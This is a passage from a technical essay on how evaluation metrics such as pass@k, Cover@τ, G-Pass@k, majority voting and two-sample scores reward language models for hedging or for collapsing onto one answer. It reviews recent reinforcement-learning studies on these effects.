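For $k = 1$ this is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which is largest at $q = 1$. For larger $k$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

The exponent is 1 at $k = 2$, so the best share equals the belief, 0.7. As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the best share approaches one half, whatever the belief is.

With more than two possible answers, the same calculation makes $1-q_i$ proportional to $p_i^{-1/(k-1)}$ for every answer $i$ that the model should ever give, where $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. If this would make $q_i$ negative, $q_i$ is set to zero.

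| $k$ | Best share of the first answer, beliefs 0.7 and 0.3 | Best shares, beliefs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.59, 0.41, 0 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

Pass@1 thus rewards collapse onto the likeliest answer, and pass@k at large $k$ rewards hedging well beyond what the model believes.

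The result for two answers at $k = 2$ holds because the estimated failure rate is then the share of pairs of attempts in which both were wrong, which is the pair form of Ferro's fair Brier score. With three answers, the two scores no longer match, because pass@2 does not depend on how the wrong samples are divided among the wrong answers, whereas the Brier score for several categories penalises concentrating them on one. For beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, no value of $k$ makes the honest shares best.

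Hedging can greatly reduce failures over repeated attempts. With these three beliefs, a model that samples in proportion to them fails on 4.3% of questions at $k = 10$, one that uses the best shares fails on 1.3%, and one that always gives the first answer fails on 40%. For a user who has a reliable checker and can make ten attempts, the model with the best shares is the most useful of the three. Hedging does harm when someone reads the sample frequencies as the model's confidence, because at large $k$ the best frequencies carry almost no information about the model's beliefs.

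None of this applies when the model can identify the right answer. Pass@k is then highest at every $k$ when all samples give that answer.

Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the temperature, a sampling setting that spreads probability more evenly over possible next words as it rises. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

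### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning that rewards each correct attempt optimises pass@1, so it should tend to remove the variety that helps at large $k$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this effect by comparing models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the starting models generally overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

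On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. This fits the claim that training narrowed the set of problems the model could solve, but the difference is only four problems. If each had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would have favoured the same model one time in eight.

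A longer experiment gives better evidence. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on olympiad-style problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other problems from that collection and on MATH500, an easier set. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
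| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved about seven fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems at $k = 256$ than the starting model, but it had improved on MATH500. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. Three beat the starting model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. Their claim that starting models "consistently" win at large $k$ is therefore too strong. Most of the drop on Omni-MATH came between steps 150 and 450, when pass@256 fell by 4.4 points while pass@1 rose by 3.2.

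A light KL penalty, the usual remedy, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower at a weight of 0.001. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large $k$, though that run was shorter and its pass@k still stayed below the starting model's.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same crossover for the same model and benchmark, over three training runs with 256 attempts per problem.

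| Omni-MATH, % | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After GRPO, average of three runs | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

Counting this as an independent replication would be unwise. Zhou's scores for the starting model and the first training run, at $k = 1$ and $k = 256$, match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though Zhou describes a longer training run with larger batches. Zhou's counts of lost problems also conflict, with 654 in one group but 201 in all groups together.

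Zhou's proposed mechanism is still worth considering. If the starting model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 92% at $k = 256$, but 92% of GRPO groups of eight contain no correct attempt. All attempts in such a group receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, and the rare correct solution can disappear before training ever rewards it.

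### When a crossover has to happen

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, attributes the crossover to competition between problems. The analysis assumes that a language model chooses among a fixed set of solution strategies in the same proportions on every problem. Suppose strategy A solves only algebra problems, which make up 90% of a test, and strategy B solves only the remaining geometry problems. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. Training that moves it to 99% A raises this to 89%. At $k = 3$ the trained model is still slightly ahead, 90% to 88%, but at $k = 4$ it is behind, 90% to 94%, because it hardly ever solves the geometry problems.

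Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any increase in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. This alone does not force the curves to cross, but they must cross if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, since training then makes those problems less likely to be solved. If a successful strategy also works on the hard problems, the curves may not cross. If every problem had its own policy, training on exact gradients would never lower any problem's success rate, so the explanation requires some sharing between problems.

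The theorem assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start, which rules out discovering a new one. It therefore does not establish that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model anything new, although Liu's abstract draws nearly that conclusion. Liu compares the theory only with Zhou's measurements.

### Results without a crossover

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary GRPO beat the starting model at pass@32 in all 24 combinations of six benchmarks and four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the average on four sets of competition mathematics rose from 46.1% to 53.5%. These results are consistent with those on Omni-MATH, where the trained model was also ahead at $k = 16$ and fell behind only somewhere between 64 and 256. A user who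 makes 32 attempts may well prefer the trained model.

*AuXSpec* (2026) is a true counterexample, at large $k$, to the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows what repeated sampling can solve. It trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of programs, and compared versions before and after reinforcement learning on about 300 problems. At $k = 256$ the trained model solved 96.3% and the starting model 85.7%, which is less than the trained model solved with eight attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved one that the trained model didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The starting model had already had supervised training on the task, so this differs from training a raw model on mathematics. Liu and *AuXSpec* also cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement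 learning can expand the set of solvable problems.

When a crossover occurs, it does not necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. Suppose the starting model splits its samples evenly between two answers to each question, one of which is right. Training then teaches it to pick the right answer on 70% of questions, and it gives only the answer it picks. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 70%. Pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 70% because the samples for each question no longer vary, even though the model knows more than it did before.

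Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Lost variety therefore does not fully explain the gap, unless raising the temperature failed to restore the variety that was lost. A higher temperature makes every word choice more random, which may not bring back an approach that training has nearly eliminated.

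They have less evidence for their further claim that the trained models use only reasoning already present in the starting model. They checked that the starting model gives high probability to the trained model's solutions, but only for 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the largest training runs.

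### Guessing at large k

Another objection to pass@k is that a correct final answer may be a lucky guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100% before any reinforcement learning. Random guessing among the 30 values would succeed 3% of the time with one attempt and 97% with 100. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of those problems with 1,024 attempts. Random guessing is the extreme case of the hedging that pass@k rewards, because the guesser has no reason to believe any of the answers.

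Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems to check whether it was sound. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the starting model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4. They also removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the pass@k curves looked much the same.

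These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole crossover, but it does make pass@k at hundreds of attempts hard to interpret when there are few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues mention a variant, CoT-Pass@k, that counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, but this requires a reliable way to judge the reasoning.

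### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, a measure that requires some reliability: the fraction of problems on which the model's success rate is at least $\tau$. For example, one model might solve every problem half of the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $\tau = 0.2$, the first covers 100% of problems and the second covers 50%. At $\tau = 0.8$, the first covers none and the second still covers 50%.

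Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem with success rate $p$,

$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau,$$

and averaging over problems, with $G(\tau)$ for Cover@τ, gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

At $k = 1$ all thresholds have equal weight. At $k = 10$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.07, and at $k = 256$, half falls on thresholds below 0.003. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures whether a model solves a problem once in a few hundred attempts. If one model has higher Cover@τ than another at every threshold, it also has higher pass@k at every $k$, but the reverse is not true, as the two models above show.

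The new measure changes how the starting models compare with the trained ones. On harder versions of the probability problems, the starting model had the best coverage at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply at a threshold of 0.025. Averaged over five kinds of problem, its coverage was 14.9% at $\tau = 0.2$ and 1.1% at $\tau = 0.8$, compared with 22.7% and 12.0% after GRPO.

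The full Cover@τ curve describes a model more informatively than a few values of pass@k, but it gives no better incentive when used as a target. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible answers. At $\tau = 0.4$, sampling the answers in those proportions gives an expected score of 70%, while sampling them equally often gives 100%. At $\tau = 0.8$, proportional sampling scores 0%, while always giving the more likely answer has an expected score of 70%.

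Cover@τ is also harder to estimate. A problem with a true success rate of $p = 0.1$ yields at least two correct answers in ten attempts 26% of the time, and would then count as covered at $\tau = 0.2$. No formula can remove this bias completely, because $n$ attempts allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in $p$ of degree $n$ or less, and a sharp threshold is not a polynomial. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree $k$, so estimating it without bias requires $n \ge k$.

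### G-Pass@k

G-Pass@k avoids the estimation problem by applying the threshold to a fixed number of attempts. It is the probability that at least a fraction $\tau$ of $k$ attempts are correct. If $j$ is the number of correct attempts required, counting sets as before gives the unbiased estimate

$$\sum_{i=j}^{k} \binom{c}{i}\binom{n-c}{k-i} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and $j = 1$ is ordinary pass@k.

For two possible answers, the incentive depends on how $j$ compares with half of $k$. If the model believes the first answer with probability $p$ above one half, setting the derivative of its expected score to zero gives

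$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k-2j+1} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $j$ is exactly half of $k$, the exponent is 1 and honest sampling is best. The smallest case is Pass@2, and the next is "at least two of four correct", the cruder of the two strictly fair rules for four members in the section on yes-or-no forecasts. When $j$ is less than half of $k$, the best model hedges. When $j$ is more than half, the solution of the equation is no longer a maximum, and the best model always gives its likeliest answer. Dragoi and colleagues note that users of G-Pass@k concentrate on thresholds from 0.5 to 1 to measure stability, but these thresholds all reward collapse, except for 0.5 with an even $k$.

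### Bayesian estimates

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, $c$ correct answers in $n$ attempts give an estimate of

$$\mu = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{with variance} \quad \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n+3}.$$

The score is the average of $\mu$ over the questions, and the variances give its margin of error. With 30 questions and four of eight attempts correct on each, the score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If two such models' scores differ by five points, there is about a 90% chance that the higher-scoring model is better. Leaderboards often omit this useful information.

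With equal numbers of attempts, the Bayesian score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. It is therefore a better-documented version of pass@1 and rewards diversity collapse in the same way.

Hariri and colleagues report that a measure of average accuracy settles on a stable ranking sooner than pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. Across eleven models, it needed about 44 attempts per question on one contest and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for the pass@k family. But they defined the correct ranking as the one by average accuracy over 80 attempts, which favors such a measure and gives a model no credit for solving more problems with several attempts. At small $k$, the choice between pass@k and average accuracy may matter little. In a later comparison of 20 models, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation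 of 0.94 between pass@2 and average accuracy on the hardest of four contests, so the two measures ordered only about six of the 190 pairs of models differently.

One could also compute a Bayesian estimate of pass@k itself, but the prior then becomes important. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, the uniform prior still implies a pass@256 of

$$1 - \frac{257}{513} \approx 0.50$$

for the next 256. That is far too optimistic for a benchmark where many problems are simply beyond the model, so at large $k$ the prior has to reflect how common such problems are.

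## Majority votes and vote shares

Pass@k assumes that a checker can identify a correct attempt. Without one, the usual way to use several attempts is to take a majority vote over their answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, each time writing out a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. A program then counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. This works best when wrong chains of reasoning lead to many different answers.

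A judge can score a vote on whether the winning answer is right or on the vote share. If seven of ten samples agree, the vote share is 0.7, which people often read as 70% confidence. These two ways of scoring give a generator very different incentives.

### The accuracy of the winner

Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart. Each has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. If $M$ is the probability that the first answer wins the vote, the winner is right with probability

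$$0.6M + 0.4(1-M) = 0.4 + 0.2M.$$

When the model gives the first answer in a share $q$ of its samples and five samples vote,

$$M = q^5 + 5q^4(1-q) + 10q^3(1-q)^2.$$

When a calibrated model has $q = 0.6$, the majority vote picks the first answer 68% of the time and the model scores 0.537. When an overconfident model has $q = 0.9$, the vote picks that answer 99% of the time and the model scores 0.598.

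| Votes | First answer in 60% of samples | First answer in 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.598 |
| 25 | 0.569 | 0.600 |
| 101 | 0.596 | 0.600 |

As the number of votes grows, the honest model's accuracy approaches the collapsed model's but never exceeds it. In the limit, the result depends only on which answer is most likely, so vote accuracy becomes the zero-one score. Majority voting therefore penalizes spread less as votes are added, but never rewards it.

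Voting also makes the pressure to narrow strong near an even split and weak once the model is narrow. With a single sample, each extra point of $q$ adds 0.2 points of accuracy. With five votes, it adds 0.35 points at $q = 0.6$ but only 0.05 at $q = 0.9$.

These criticisms apply to voting as a scoring rule, not as a way of getting answers. Voting reduces the accuracy a model loses through honest spread. A model with $q = 0.6$ trails one that always gives the first answer by eight points when users take one sample, but by less than half a point when they take 101.

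### The calibration of the vote share

The ranking reverses if we treat the share of votes for the first answer as a probability and apply the Brier score. The table uses five votes and the same 60% questions. Higher vote accuracy and lower Brier scores are better.

| Share of samples giving the first answer | Vote accuracy | Plug-in Brier score | Fair Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.2880 | 0.2400 |
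| 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.2875 | 0.2406 |
| 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.3480 | 0.3300 |
| 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |

The plug-in score is best at 0.625 instead of 0.6, but this small exaggeration improves the score by only 0.0005, and the rule still penalizes gross overconfidence heavily. For questions like these, scoring the vote share at all matters far more than using the fair version. The fair version matters more when the model has good reason to be confident. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, a model that always gives that answer gets the best plug-in score with five votes, 0.100, while the honest model gets 0.108.

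On a single question, the correction subtracts 0.06 from the score when the votes split three to two, 0.04 when they split four to one, and nothing when they are unanimous. With more than two possible answers, the correction requires every answer's share, as in Ferro's sum over categories. The winner's share alone is not enough, because the event being tested ("the winner is right") then depends on the same samples as the forecast.

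Looking only at the winner's share can also make a model look overconfident when its sampling probabilities are exactly right. With $q = 0.6$ and five votes, the winner's share averages 0.70, since whichever answer gets more votes counts as the winner, but the winner is right only 54% of the time. About 9% of the votes are unanimous, and the unanimous answer is right in just 58% of those cases. A plot of accuracy against the winner's share would therefore suggest that the model is badly calibrated. The discrepancy comes from the small number of votes. With very many votes, the average share and the accuracy both approach 0.60.

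### Noise in forecasts and noise in labels

Noise in a vote share makes the forecast noisy. Noise in the label that a forecast has to match is less harmful, because it adds the same amount to every method's score and so doesn't change their ranking. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* uses the model's success rate on a question as the label and estimates it from 100 responses, which adds at most 0.0025 to each score.

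Suppose one of the competing methods is a vote share from five samples. Noise in the vote share can add as much as 0.05 to that method's score only, which is twenty times the largest addition from the labels. Correcting the labels does not remove this addition. A developer tuning the generator should remove it from the score, as with weather ensembles.

Label noise does more harm when the label itself is the forecast. A test in the paper used the correctness of a single response to predict pass@k on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For the model Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.054 at $k = 1$ and 0.154 at $k = 64$. A probe, a small linear model that reads the network's internal activations before the network answers, had errors of 0.047 and 0.013 at the same values of $k$.

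The majority answer's vote share can also differ widely from the model's success rate, however many samples are drawn. If a model gives one wrong answer in 80% of its samples and the right answer in the other 20%, the majority answer's vote share converges to 0.8, while the model's success rate is 0.2.

### When voting makes answers worse

Voting lowers accuracy on such questions. If the right answer appears in 40% of samples and a single wrong answer in the other 60%, one sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five samples 32%, a vote of 25 samples 15%, and a vote of 101 samples 2%.

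Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, points out that the right answer can win with less than 50% of samples, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. A right answer with 40% of samples wins in the long run if the wrong ones have 25%, 20% and 15%, but loses if one of them has 45%. The outcome can therefore depend on how the program groups answers. If the model writes the right answer as "42" in 25% of samples and "42.0" in 20%, a wrong answer with 30% beats both, but loses once the program counts the two forms together.

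A simple bound gives the speed at which a wrong leader locks in. Let $u$ be the probability of the leading wrong answer and $v$ that of the right one. Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability $v$, down by one with probability $u$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For any $t > 1$, the chance that the lead is not negative after $b$ votes is at most the average of $t^{\text{lead}}$, which is $(1-u-v+vt+u/t)^b$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{u/v}$ makes this as small as possible:

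$$P(\text{right answer wins}) \le \left[1 - (\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\right]^b.$$

Li and Long (2026) use this bound in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* to describe voting as amplifying the most common answer, whether right or wrong. With $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.3$, the right answer makes up 30% of the samples but wins a vote of 64 samples at most 3.4% of the time.

Mouzouni writes that more samples make a wrong answer look more certain. This is true in the sense that repeating the vote gives the same wrong answer more reliably, but the winner's vote share falls on average, from 0.70 with five votes towards 0.60 in the 60/40 example. Adding votes therefore increasingly misleads a user who takes stability as a sign of correctness, while a user who reads the share is misled by a fixed amount, which can be measured only on questions with known answers.

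Li and Long drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems with gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these cases, the right answer never appeared. On 6.6% of all problems, for each model, the right answer appeared but lost the vote, and a reliable checker would have selected it.

On harder questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that majority voting hurt accuracy on more questions than it helped. The test used GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

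These results are consistent because the count ignores the size of each change. A fall in accuracy from 5% to 0% on one question counts as much as a rise from 40% to 100% on another. When the right answer is usually in the minority, small losses will outnumber large gains. The average is still the better measure for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and by that measure voting helps slightly here. That gain is fragile, though, since Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with and without voting on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for confirmation.

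The vote shares from this test are more worrying than the vote accuracy.

| Vote share of the winner | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Winner right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Winner right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

With 64 samples, the standard deviation of an answer's vote share is at most about six points, so sampling noise cannot explain a group with vote shares above 75% and accuracy of 29%. These models' answers are too concentrated for their accuracy. Qwen is the better evidence for this, because Llama's accuracy on this test is close to chance.

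Bahuguna also tried to use the share to decide when to vote. The rule took eight samples, accepted the most common answer if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64. It matched a full vote to within 0.2 points while using 63% to 71% of the samples. Using the share this way saved computing time but did not identify the questions on which voting does harm.

The probability that the model assigns to its final answer after writing out its reasoning is no substitute for the vote share. Bahuguna compared the option that Qwen chose with the next best option at that point. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds in favor of the chosen option were at least 780 million to one. Among samples for the same question, the odds were not detectably higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The uncertainty evidently lies in which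 chain of reasoning the model writes, and a single output can't reveal it as repeated sampling can.

These are small, older models, and the most common answer is wrong less often with better models. But agreement can mislead with strong models too. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues on financial questions that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer correctly about nine times in ten. Of the remaining errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the question. This is only indirect evidence about votes, which measure agreement across repeated samples of one prompt.

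### The majority answer as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the majority vote to train a model on questions without known answers. The model samples a group of rollouts, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Rollouts that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. An ordinary method such as GRPO then updates the model. If five of eight rollouts agree, each of the five has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29, whether the five are right or wrong.

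The average reward of a group is the vote share of its most common answer. For two answers and five rollouts, its expected value is 0.69 when the model gives each answer half the time, 0.70 when it gives one of them 60% of the time, 0.90 at 90%, and 1 when it always gives the same answer. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so complete collapse onto either one gets the highest possible reward.

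One reason such training helps is that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards, as Mehrish and Vascon (2026) explain in *CoRE*. Suppose three of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, one is right and the other four give four different wrong answers. The three are wrongly rewarded and the right one is wrongly denied a reward, but the other four correctly get nothing. At the start of training, the model's majority vote is also right more often than a single sample, so moving each sample towards the vote raises average accuracy.

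In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain and its downside. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions without their answers. The last column shows their own method, which does not apply the training signal to the final answer.

| Qwen2.5-7B, % | Before | Majority reward | Answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 4.4 | 15.6 | 12.7 |
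| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC, average accuracy | 22.4 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| AMC, pass@8 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500, average accuracy | 49.2 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| MATH-500, pass@4 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 83.4 |

The fall on AIME is only three problems out of 30, but there is also a fall on AMC. The starting model is ahead here at 8 and 16 attempts, whereas when Yue and colleagues trained with true answers, it generally caught up only after tens or hundreds.

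Llama-3.2-3B shows the collapse more clearly. After training on the majority reward, its average accuracy over 16 attempts at AIME 2024 and its pass@16 were both 6.67%, which means it solved two of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the rest. Before training, it had solved seven of them at least once.

In longer training on a separate set of problems, accuracy first rose and then fell sharply as the number of distinct final answers shrank. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and then across batches. Ye and colleagues attribute this to parameters that all questions share. When training raises the probability of a winning answer on one question, it also raises that answer's probability slightly on the others, so the answer wins there more often too. Once all rollouts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't move the model away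 from that answer. A KL penalty gives little protection because changing a few answer tokens adds much less to the penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. Their proof shows that the collapsed state is stable and that a feedback loop leads towards it. The proof assumes that one answer is already winning more often than the rest, so it doesn't show that every training run must collapse.

### Majority bias and sampling noise

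Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority label into two parts. Take a question with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's commoner answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ rollouts picks the less common answer by chance. The label is then wrong with probability

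$$U = B + (1-2B)V.$$

Only $V$ depends on the number of rollouts. If the model's more common answer has a share of 60%, $V$ is 32% with five rollouts, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. More rollouts therefore make a correct label more likely when the more common answer is right, but less likely when it is wrong, because the vote is then correct only if the less common answer wins by chance. If the more common answer is wrong on 30% of questions, the overall share of wrong labels falls from 43% with five rollouts to 31% with 101, but more rollouts cannot bring it below 30%.

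Ye and colleagues' results fit this account. With answers masked, the model's average scores were 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4 with 8, 16 and 64 rollouts per question, although training took five times as long with 64 rollouts as with 8. Sampling noise apparently did not limit the model's performance.

### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues address the noise, because the model's own samples cannot reveal the bias. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of rollouts in which one agrees with the label and the other doesn't. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in agreement with the label, which keeps the update small. It skips unanimous questions, but stores their rollouts and returns to them if a later vote gives a different answer.

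PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, although in two of those 24 every method collapsed. It prevented serious damage in other cases. For example, on a set of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the majority reward lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. But the method still rates a confident but wrong majority as reliable, so it is least conservative where errors would be most systematic.

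Ye and colleagues mask the tokens of the final answer so that the rewards change only the reasoning. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with the vote share of each rollout's answer, and add extra votes with little compute by showing the model two of its solutions and asking for a short verdict. Training stayed stable over ten passes through the data, and collapse returned when they removed the mask. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the normal signal did not cause collapse, but three quarters led to rapid collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, against 41.4% for the majority reward at its best checkpoint and 43.9% for training with true answers.

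That is a good result for a method without labels. The mask blocks the easiest route to collapse, but it does not change the incentive. Averaged over a group, the new reward is the sum of the squared vote shares (before the extra votes), which is still largest when all rollouts agree. Masking also did not remove the losses in pass@k on AIME and AMC.

CoRE is designed to choose a better label. It links rollouts that reach the same answer, with stronger links where their reasoning is similar and the model gave its own text a high probability, and takes the label from the most tightly connected group. A correct minority can therefore be chosen over a larger wrong group, but without help from the model's confidence, eight correct rollouts need links 3.3 times as strong as those of 24 wrong ones. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 points with CoRE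 and 20.4 with the plain majority reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA Diamond, accuracy reached 28.7% with CoRE and 21.2% with the majority reward, but simply weighting each vote by the model's confidence gave 36.2%. Rollouts with other answers still get no reward, so CoRE can change which answer the model collapses onto but does not encourage it to keep its answers diverse.

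## Scoring text generators from two samples

Most language models compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer can apply the logarithmic score directly, without drawing samples. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a model that cannot be scored this way. CALM writes text in chunks of usually four tokens. A small network called an autoencoder first learns to compress each chunk into a list of 128 numbers and to recover the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. The language model then predicts the next list instead of the next token, so it needs only a quarter as many steps.

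These lists have infinitely many possible values, and CALM has no way to compute a probability for each. Like the weather models trained on fair scores, it takes an input and some random numbers and returns one sampled output. The logarithmic score (cross-entropy) requires the model's probability for the text that actually followed, so it can't be used for training or evaluation. CALM's training loss can't replace it for comparing models, because the size of that loss depends on how the autoencoder arranges the chunks.

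### Two samples and a reference

The simplest measure would draw one continuation and check whether it matches the real text. This is the count of agreements again, and it favours a model that always gives the likeliest continuation. Shao and colleagues correct it with a second sample. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent samples for the same context and $y$ the real continuation. The score is

$$s = \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = y\} + \mathbf{1}\{x_2 = y\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = x_2\},$$

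and higher is better. If the model gives continuation $x$ the probability $P(x)$, each of the first two terms averages to $P(y)$. Both samples equal $x$ with probability $P(x)^2$, so the last term averages to the sum of these squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\,s = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2.$$

This is one minus the Brier score for several categories. If $y$ itself follows the distribution $Q$, averaging over $y$ and completing the square gives

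$$\sum_x Q(x)^2 - \sum_x \left(P(x) - Q(x)\right)^2.$$

The model cannot change the first sum, and the second is zero only when $P = Q$. Two samples are therefore enough to give an unbiased estimate and the right incentive. The quantity $1 - s$ equals Ferro's fair Brier score for a set of two members.

Suppose a context has two possible continuations with true probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, as in the rain example.

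| Share of samples giving the likelier continuation | One sample matches the text | Two samples match each other | Two-sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (faithful) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 (collapsed) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

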